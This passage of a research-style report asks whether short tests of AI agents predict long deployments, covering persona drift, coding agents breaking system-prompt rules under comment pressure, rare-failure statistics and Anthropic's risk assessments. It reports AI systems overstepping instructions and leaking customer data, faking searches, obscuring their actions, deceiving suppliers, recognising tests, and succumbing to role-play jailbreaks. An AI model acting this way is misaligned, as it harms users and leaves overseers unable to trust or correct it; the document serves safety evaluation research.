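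The same alignment examples can teach models different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their earlier documents covered different specifications. A developer who looked only at the alignment examples could not have predicted which values either model would apply in new situations.

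Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less optimistic in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov's report. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These claims summarise experience in a post about research priorities, so we can't use them to estimate how often such training fails.

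The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team describes the methods that worked best after many attempts, and its first attempt is a good example of what Lindsey describes. Developers still have to train a model and test it widely to find out whether a method carries over. Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment and to explain past misconduct, including cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computer systems.

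### When a model leaves its usual character

Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what the models themselves think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Together with the effect of the name, this suggests that some good behaviour depends on the model playing its usual character. If so, an agent that moves out of character could lose a disposition without any change to its weights.

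In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character inside the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, they used five different prompts telling the model to play the role and asked it 240 questions. They then averaged the activations over the answers to get a typical pattern for each role.

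These patterns varied most along a dimension with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default character, the Assistant, was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted the roles' average pattern from the Assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is behaving like the Assistant.

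The models more readily claimed to be someone else when the team artificially pushed them away from the Assistant. Qwen, prompted to act as an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when pushed it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In models that had only been pretrained, the same direction favoured helpful human types such as therapists. The Assistant therefore seems to be built partly from characters learned in pretraining.

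To see which conversations move a model along the axis, the team had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature moved them far from it.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message simply pushed the model a little further, the messages should predict its movement better. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. But a message late in a conversation also reflects the earlier conversation. Sending the same message after different histories would separate the two influences.

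A model can also return to its usual persona after leaving it. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. Ordinary questions about how to do research then moved it back towards the Assistant persona. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeats, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

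The team then tried to prevent the movement with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. At selected layers, it replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the method adds 2v and moves the position to 5. A position of 7 stays as it is.

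In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced by nearly 60% the harmful replies to prompts that use role-play to get around safety training. Scores on tests of maths, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall. But those prompts had worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter must still have worked with it. None of the models was a frontier or reasoning model, and other models simulated the users.

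Staying in character also doesn't guarantee a particular objective. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's distance from the Assistant and its later harmful replies. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. An agent could replace a library without being asked while still sounding like a helpful consultant, and a monitor that tracked only its distance from the Assistant would probably miss this.

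### Which instructions give way

Coding agents can abandon their instructions even though coding tends to keep models in character. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They used OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model work on real code, with three small, fast models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

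Each agent received 12 requests in random order to add features to a modest codebase. A file of standing instructions, which OpenCode puts into the system prompt, contained a rule that favoured one value over another:

- **Utility or privacy.** The agent had to pass on customer records either with names and contact details or anonymized.
- **Convenience or security.** It had to write test passwords into the code or keep them out.
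- **Efficiency or security.** It had to trust an earlier login check to save time or repeat the check before sensitive operations.

The researchers tested both versions of each rule, with and without pressure to break it. The pressure came from comments in the code, which ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy problem. They ran each combination ten times.

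| Model | Utility or privacy | Convenience or security | Efficiency or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Strong drift towards privacy | Growing drift towards security | Drift towards security, in every run by request 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clear drift towards privacy | Growing drift towards security | Almost none |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Drift towards utility | Violations that were probably mistakes | None, except in one run |

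GPT-5 mini and Haiku abandoned rules that conflicted with privacy or security much more readily than rules that protected privacy or security. GPT-5 mini never violated the utility rule without pressure, but did so almost every time under pressure. Haiku has a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test, yet comments in a file were enough to make it disregard its system prompt. This resembles the earlier finding that a short test of the instruction hierarchy poorly predicts later obedience.

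Forgetfulness could explain part of the asymmetry. In the convenience tests, a program checked whether the code contained the passwords, so an agent that forgot to include them counted as choosing security. Without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok left the passwords out more often as the run went on, but a second model that looked for deliberate violations found none in those runs. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation for the efficiency result, because GPT-5 mini had to add a login check that its instructions explicitly forbade. The same is true of the utility result, because the agent had to switch anonymization on or off each time.

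In these cases, the trained values carried over to a new setting very well and overrode obedience to the system prompt, which is also a trained disposition. Testing each disposition separately would not have revealed which would take priority. It is also not always clear that obedience should. A careful engineer who read in a code comment that auditors had found a serious violation might stop and ask, but Saebo and colleagues counted refusals as neither compliance nor violation. Attackers could exploit the tendency to put these values above the system prompt, for example by inventing a security problem to stop an agent from carrying out a legitimate instruction.

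### Can trained values predict the direction of drift?

Someone who knew that developers train models to protect privacy and security could have predicted the direction of most of the drift in GPT-5 mini and Haiku. Even if such predictions don't prevent drift, a developer could use them to focus monitoring on instructions that conflict with those values. In the trading experiments, agents also drifted away from profit more than from low emissions.

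Grok is an exception to the tendency to put privacy first. Under pressure, it sent out customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, although its privacy rule allowed no exceptions. In one case, it acknowledged the rule but overrode it, citing comments about the need for accurate data. Saebo and colleagues suspect that Grok had weaker safety training. Because models can differ in what they prioritize, predicting a model's behavior requires measuring that model's values.

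The evidence is also somewhat circular. The researchers use the asymmetry in drift to measure what a model values, so the same asymmetry can't also confirm the claim that values predict drift. A proper test would measure a model's preferences between pairs of values first, predict which rules will fail, and then run the agents. GPT-5 mini favoured security in two different codebases, which partly supports this claim, but Haiku drifted towards security in one of them and hardly at all in the other.

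The comments always argued for the value opposed to the rule, so they set the direction in which the agents drifted. The trained values mainly determined whether the argument persuaded the agents. Without pressure, the agents made few deliberate violations, so we can't tell from these runs which way an agent would drift over a long period if no one pushed it. The migration in the library example involves no conflict between safety and convenience. Saebo and colleagues tested only values related to safety and don't know whether the pattern extends to choices such as the one between readable and fast code.

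Some variation remained between runs of the same model. In the tests of efficiency and security, Grok broke its rule at every request in one of its ten runs, while the other nine had no recorded violations. In that one run, Grok seems to have settled on a course early and kept to it. The order of requests and the choice of comments also varied between runs, so the difference may have come from what Grok read first.

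Behaviour in tests partly predicts behaviour in use. OpenAI found that models which did better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in production. The rates differed, though, and models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A test may therefore be better for choosing between two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

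All these results come from short episodes: single dilemmas, conversations of up to 15 turns, and runs of 12 coding requests. GPT-5 mini never violated the efficiency rule at the start of the coding runs, but by the ninth request it violated the rule in every run. An agent that handled ten requests an hour would finish all 12 in 72 minutes. After several weeks, its context would also contain its own summaries, decisions and unfinished projects, which had little time to accumulate in these experiments.

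## What can short tests prove about long runs?

Suppose a developer tests the coding agent in 3,000 short episodes, and it never takes on work that nobody assigned. If the agent fails in a share p of such episodes, and each episode is independent of the others, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

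(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% per episode. At that rate, a run of 1,000 independent episodes has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one failure.

| Clean tests | Upper limit per episode | Upper limit for a run of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

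To show that the risk of failure over a whole run is at most 1%, the tests must contain about 300 times as many episodes as the run, with no failures. The 1% is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because an agent that never fails would have the same test record.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) makes the same point about success. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, a 10-step task succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task 90% and a 1,000-step task 37%. Benchmarks mostly use short and medium tasks, so they mostly test lengths at which the success rate has fallen little.

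The steps of a real run aren't independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents make errors more often after an error than before it, and recommends treating each task as one cluster of related observations. If an early event determines how an agent behaves for the rest of a run, 3,000 clean steps from 30 runs are closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. Thirty clean runs are only evidence that the failure rate is below about 10% per run.

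Failures can also cluster in different ways at the same average rate. At 0.1% per episode, a run of 1,000 episodes contains one failure on average. That average could come from every run failing once, or from one run in a thousand failing in every episode. An agent that adopts an unassigned objective and keeps it would produce the second pattern, which is serious when it occurs but easy to miss in a small sample of runs.

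### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An ordinary test samples one reply to each query and records whether it was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour being tested. A query with a probability of 0.001 will usually look harmless in a single test, but the estimate shows that the behaviour is possible and how close the model is to producing it.

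Their method extrapolates from the worst queries in a small test set to the worst one in a much larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws, suggests that −ln Q(n) should often fall by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n at the same rate bring it to 3.9, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is e^(−3.9), or about 2%.

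Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They mostly forecast whether Claude models would reveal specific information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the example they highlight, which extrapolates from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin.

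They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere, using multiple-choice questions and varying the system prompt. On questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

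All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave the effect of a distribution shift to later work. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that will receive roughly the same kinds of queries next month as it did last month. Their set-up also draws each query independently, so the model's earlier replies don't affect later queries.

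### Estimating very small probabilities

Several methods from 2026 estimate rare failures directly. One approach, importance sampling, draws samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model writes a particular bad reply 10% of the time and the original would write it one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 0.00001 of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the altered model by steering the original's activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the original's weights instead.

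Yang's team tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest kind of event, the appearance of a particular token, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below one in 10 million. But the correction gets harder as the text gets longer, because it is a product with one factor per token. If the altered model differs from the original by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the correction is a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. A few samples with very large corrections can then dominate the estimate, and an agent working for a week writes far more than 1,000 tokens.

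Another approach breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate the probability of replies that run far too long. For example, they might find the prompts that lead to the longest tenth of replies, then search among similar prompts for the longest tenth of those, and so on. Four of these stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only their replies. However, the probabilities depend on the prompts used, which were artificial strings of tokens. The researchers describe their results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

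With either approach, developers still need to know what to look for. They can automatically count overlong replies or uses of a forbidden word, but an agent might take up any of countless unassigned projects, such as a library migration, and developers can't list them all in advance.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make test situations resemble real ones as closely as possible, as described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the model's rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

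The replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. They predicted the actual rates less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

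Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the production software. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the test software had matched production exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though an older model had written the earlier replies in each conversation. This is good evidence that a history written by one model can stand in for one written by its successor, at least in chat.

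This is weaker evidence about agents. Each replay covers only one reply, and in a chat, a person writes every other message and can steer the conversation back on course. In a long run, the agent writes most of the context, and a small difference between the two models could compound over hundreds of replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

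The researchers also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which the new model needs working tools. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

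Replays also reduce the risk that a model has a clean record because it detected the tests. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations. If an agent behaves better when it detects a test, 300,000 clean tests mainly put an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in tests.

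The number of samples still limits what short tests can detect. Williams and colleagues note that a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.

### Situations that the agent creates itself

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much it can matter that a program's actions determine what it sees next. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert. If a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, most of its examples show the car in the middle of the road. Once a small mistake takes the car to the edge, the program has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another.

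Suppose the program makes a mistake at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the expert reaches. Over T steps, it can then incur an extra cost of up to

T² · ε.

With an error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, compounding mistakes could add up to 1,000² · 0.0001 = 100 steps' worth of cost. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected cost would be 1,000 · 0.0001 = 0.1. So the same test result is compatible with costs that differ by a factor of a thousand.

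An agent that never recovers from a mistake can lose many steps even if its average error rate is low. If its chance of a first mistake is 0.0001 at each step of a 1,000-step run, about 9.5% of runs go wrong, on average around the middle. Those runs lose about 500 steps each, so the average loss across all runs is about 48 steps. The average loss is greatest when all the risk is at the first step. An agent with a 10% chance of a mistake at that step and none afterwards has the same average error rate, but it loses all 1,000 steps in a tenth of its runs, for an average loss of exactly 100. An average per-step error rate doesn't include when mistakes occur, which can matter as much as their number in a path-dependent run.

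The bound depends on several conditions:

- The error rate applies to situations that the expert reaches, which are the ones a test set usually contains.
- The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, so a single disastrous action doesn't count for more than an ordinary mistake.
- There is an expert whose actions define what counts as a mistake. For an agent's objective, this would have to be an ideal agent that always pursues the assigned one.
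- The result is a worst case. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the cost reaches it, but most problems are milder.

The bound is also useless for long enough runs. At 10,000 steps with the same error rate, it allows the agent to go wrong at every step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the conditions for a much better result. If ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and an expert who took over after any one mistake could limit its total extra cost to u, then the bound is

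u · T · ε.

With u = 1, the bound for the same 1,000 steps is 0.1, and with u = 5 it is 0.5. If the expert cannot repair the damage at all, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. In the paper's training method, DAgger, the program acts, the expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the program is then trained again on those labels. A developer who wants the better bound therefore needs to measure error rates on the agent's own histories, including those in which something has already gone wrong.

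Later theory gives less reason to expect the quadratic bound to apply, but it doesn't show that short tests can predict performance on long runs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses programs that learn by maximizing the probability of an expert's actions, as language models do when they learn to predict text. It proves that the amount of data such a program needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the run, provided that the total reward for a run has a fixed range and the program can represent the expert's behaviour. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the programs' performance relative to the expert did not get worse as runs got longer.

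However, each demonstration in their proof is a complete run, so a collection of ten-minute demonstrations would not give the same guarantee for a week-long run. The proof also requires that the program can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without this condition, next-token prediction can produce a model whose error grows in proportion to the length of the text, even when a much better model of the same type exists. Nobody knows whether today's models could exactly represent an ideal agent working for a month, and nobody has a large set of recordings of such an agent.

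Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts, which exposes the agents to some of their own mistakes, much as DAgger does. This should help with mistakes that can occur within a training episode, but it helps less with situations that arise only in runs many times longer.

### Can any limit hold in every context?

A developer could avoid all these difficulties with the kind of limit described earlier, which holds at every step in every possible context. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that training can produce such a limit. Its theorem states that if a model has any nonzero chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it even more likely.

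The proof treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, like the two-character mixture described earlier, and requires that the components write distinguishably different text. According to the conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, the result applies to models with frozen weights, and the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour was at the start. Since ln(1,000,000) is twice ln(1,000), training that reduces a behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million would only double that length.

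The theorem proves that such a prompt exists, but not how often an agent would meet it. An adversary can search for one, while an agent left to itself might run for years without writing one. In the two-character mixture, the agent's own text doesn't raise the average weight of the bad character. So the theorem doesn't predict that long runs go wrong, but it does mean that a limit on what an agent will do must usually be stated for a distribution of contexts. The relevant distribution is the one the agent's own runs produce.

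Controls outside the model can still hold in every context. If the scaffold gives the agent no permission to change the customer database, the agent cannot change it directly, no matter how its notes have developed, as long as the permission system works. This protects the database, but it doesn't limit which objective the agent pursues.

### Restarting from the middle of a run

To test an agent in situations created by its own earlier actions, developers can save the state of a run at several points and continue from each many times. Bigelow and colleagues used this resampling method on short answers, but it can also be applied to an agent and its surroundings. If none of 300 continuations from a saved state fail, the upper limit on the failure rate from that state is 1%. If the rate is near zero from one saved state and high from the next, a fork probably lies between them.

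Starting a test from the middle of a long run can reveal failures that tests of the first few steps miss. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations averaging about 15 turns, many with an adversarial user, and found that some failures appeared only after several safe steps.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check whether short tests predict long runs. The developer divides a task into stages, measures how often the agent passes each one from a clean checkpoint, and multiplies the results. An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of full runs. If it actually does so in 10%, the horizon residual is

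ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.4.

The residual is zero if the short tests predicted the full run correctly, positive if the run went worse than predicted, and negative if it went better, perhaps because the agent noticed and fixed its own mistakes.

Coding benchmarks show large differences between clean checkpoints and full runs. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a clean copy of the code, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Ordinary compounding over four or five stages, each with an 80% pass rate, could produce a drop of that size, so the difference alone doesn't show that an agent's history harmed it.

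ChainSWE gives stronger evidence because it compares success rates on each bug. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs in the chain had correct fixes, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when the earlier fixes were correct. These results measure competence, so an agent that struggles with its own messy code may still be pursuing the right objective. A developer could make the same comparison for objectives by recording at each checkpoint whether the agent would stop once someone else had made the tests pass.

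Restarts can also make rare events practical to study. Suppose an agent adopts the library migration only after three developments: it blames the library for an error, it writes a plan to replace it everywhere, and it continues after the tests pass. If each happens in 1% of the runs that reached the previous one, a developer would need about a million complete runs to see the whole sequence once. With 1,000 restarts at each stage, or 3,000 partial runs in total, they would expect about ten successes per stage and could multiply the three success rates to estimate how often the whole sequence happens. Engineers use this technique, called splitting, to estimate rare failures of communication networks. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that splitting requires a simulator that can resume from a saved state with fresh randomness.

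An agent's surroundings are harder to save than its text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes restored agents that repeat completed actions, including payments. Unless the test also restores the files, accounts and inboxes, the continued run starts from a situation that never occurred.

The choice of saved states limits what can be concluded from the results. If a developer restarts only from runs that looked suspicious, the measured failure rate will overstate the rate in ordinary use, and correcting it requires knowing how often such states arise. Splitting has a related weakness because it finds only routes that pass through the stages someone has chosen. The estimate would miss an agent that starts the migration because a web page recommended it, without ever blaming the library for an error.

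### Full-length runs, many seeds and many tasks

Developers can avoid assumptions about how short stages combine by testing the agent for as long as they intend to use it. Three hundred week-long runs without a failure, on a representative sample of tasks, would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate per run. The runs could happen in parallel, so the test would take a week, but it would use 300 weeks of agent time. If the agent carries its memory forward, developers would also learn little about its second week, because it would begin that week with notes that no tested agent had at the start.

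*Emergence World* (2026) argues for tests that last weeks to months. It says researchers cannot confidently apply the results of short tests to long runs, or the reverse, until they have measured how far behaviour in the two diverges. It also asks whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. If it does, developers could watch the first few hours of each run and test fewer full-length runs.

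A full-length run can still end too soon to show a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that failures tend to begin many steps before their symptoms appear. Checking only the files would miss an agent that has adopted the migration in its notes but hasn't yet changed the code.

Runs that finish early also complicate the statistics. Suppose 100 agents start work, 60 finish within ten hours, and 4 of the remaining 40 later drift into another project, so 4% of runs drifted. If the analyst treats the 60 finished runs as cut off, as though they might have drifted later, the estimate becomes 10%. The 4% figure describes tasks that end when the work is done. The 10% figure would suit agents that receive a new task as soon as they finish, if the 60 that finished early would have drifted at the same rate as the other 40.

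Developers must also decide how to divide their runs between tasks and seeds of the same task. Suppose 1% of tasks always lead the agent to adopt an unassigned objective. A test of 10 tasks with 300 seeds each contains 3,000 runs but has a 90% chance of including none of those tasks. A test of 3,000 tasks with one seed each would almost certainly include some. If every task instead has the same 0.1% risk on each run, both tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

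Testing many tasks is better for finding failures, while running the same task with many seeds is better for explaining them. If 3 of 300 runs of one task go wrong, the cause must include something that happened during the run, such as a fork or a different tool result. If a task is run with only one seed and fails, the result doesn't show whether it would always fail. Using many seeds also shows how much runs vary, but even if all 300 runs of one task agree, the agent may pursue a different objective on the next task.

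### Measuring whether deviations shrink

Evidence that the agent recovers from deviations would improve the bound the most. Suppose that 80% of a deviation remains after each step, as in the earlier example of fading drift. A deviation that causes a loss of 1 at first then causes losses of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With 0.1 new deviations expected over 1,000 steps, the expected total loss is 0.5, compared with the worst case of 100. If 99% of a deviation remains after each step, the total for one deviation rises to 100 and the expected loss to about 10, so slow recovery helps much less.

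To test whether an agent recovers from a deviation, a developer can introduce one at a known point, let the agent continue, and compare the result with runs from the same point without the deviation. If the agent recovers, the difference should shrink and stay small. A few hundred steps may be enough to estimate how fast it shrinks, so this is one of the few short tests with direct implications for long runs.

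The deviations should come from the agent's own earlier runs. The weak effect of handwritten doubts in the blackmail experiment suggests that a handwritten deviation may seem to fade faster than a real one. The developer needs to check the agent's files and memory as well as its latest actions. A plan in a notes file can sit unused for several hours, then influence everything the agent does after rereading it.

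Even a reliable recovery rate applies only to deviations like those tested. An agent might recover from every small deviation and still settle on the migration once it is more than halfway there. Testers could look for this boundary by introducing larger and larger deviations until the agent no longer recovers. Ordinary runs would then show how close agents usually get to the boundary, even if none crosses it.

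From those distances, a developer could try to forecast how often an agent will cross the boundary, much as Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a deployment from the worst ones in a test. The forecast would work only if large deviations arise in the same way as small ones. For example, knowing that an agent often spends a few extra minutes tidying code might not help predict how often it will conclude that the whole library should be removed.

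## What do current risk assessments assume about goals formed in deployment?

Before an AI company lets a new model work on its own, someone has to judge how dangerous the model is, using test results, experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training process. Anthropic publishes its judgements in risk reports. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

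### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or undermining decisions inside a government. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and argues that each poses little risk.

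| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive (present in a wide range of situations) | It very probably doesn't exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent (present only on particular inputs) | The expected harm is low | Likely |

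Anthropic gives four reasons to think that its models have no unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed none. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot, though Anthropic is less confident in this argument since a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic also thinks its training process is unlikely to have produced misbehaviour that appears in deployment but not in training. Finally, its alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the trained model, found no such misalignment.

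These reasons depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. If a model couldn't hide a dangerous goal, the fact that nobody has seen one is evidence that it doesn't have one.

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so its risk rating also depends on what it thinks they were trying to do. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had actively obscured what they did. The company didn't think this tendency significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) states the underlying view in a heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In August, the company still thought its models' misalignment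 went no further than trying to do well at the task at hand.

This is a claim about objectives, since it explains the misconduct by the outcome the model was working towards. The explanation is plausible, and it also fits the vending agents that deceived their suppliers for profit. But it is less reassuring for longer tasks. An agent that cheats to finish a ten-minute job has no reason to keep cheating once it is done, whereas one that has turned a repair into a migration may have weeks of work left and will resume the project from its notes in every new session.

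### What a clean audit rules out

A clean audit is evidence only against goals that the audit would have found. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that training gave a model a dangerous goal, and another 5% chance that the model has none at release but will adopt one in deployment. The developer then runs an audit that finds 95% of dangerous goals present at the time, and it finds nothing.

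| | Before the audit | After a clean audit | After a clean audit that never misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goal from training | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Dangerous goal adopted later | 5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Total | 10% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The audit removes nearly all of the risk it can detect, so about 95% of the remaining risk comes from goals that form after the audit. Improving the audit further would hardly reduce that remaining risk.

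The 95% may also be too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal a problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also accepts that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

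The example understates what audits can show, because an audit can also test how readily a model adopts new goals. If auditors place the model in the middle of long runs and find that deviations fade, they should also lower their estimate of the chance that it will adopt a new goal later.

Anthropic also draws on its experience with earlier deployed models. This is better evidence about goals formed in deployment, because those models could have formed some. It supports a conclusion about the new model only if the new model has similar dispositions and works under similar conditions. Even a model with similar dispositions would not meet this requirement if it did longer tasks or shared more memory between copies.

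Anthropic's division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment classifies a model by the range of inputs on which it would misbehave. This implicitly assumes that the inputs come from outside, but in a long deployment, agents produce much of what they later read. A dangerous goal might at first appear on one input in a million, then get into a file that thousands of agents read every day. The goal would have gone from context-dependent to pervasive without any change to the model's weights, and the evidence that pervasive misalignment was very unlikely would all date from before the goal spread.

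Anthropic lists four limitations. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. A model's propensities might change suddenly with scale, from one model to a larger one. Models may also have stronger covert capabilities, or be more aware of tests, than Anthropic believes. The list does not include the possibility that a model's motivations change while it is at work.

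### A goal that starts in one session

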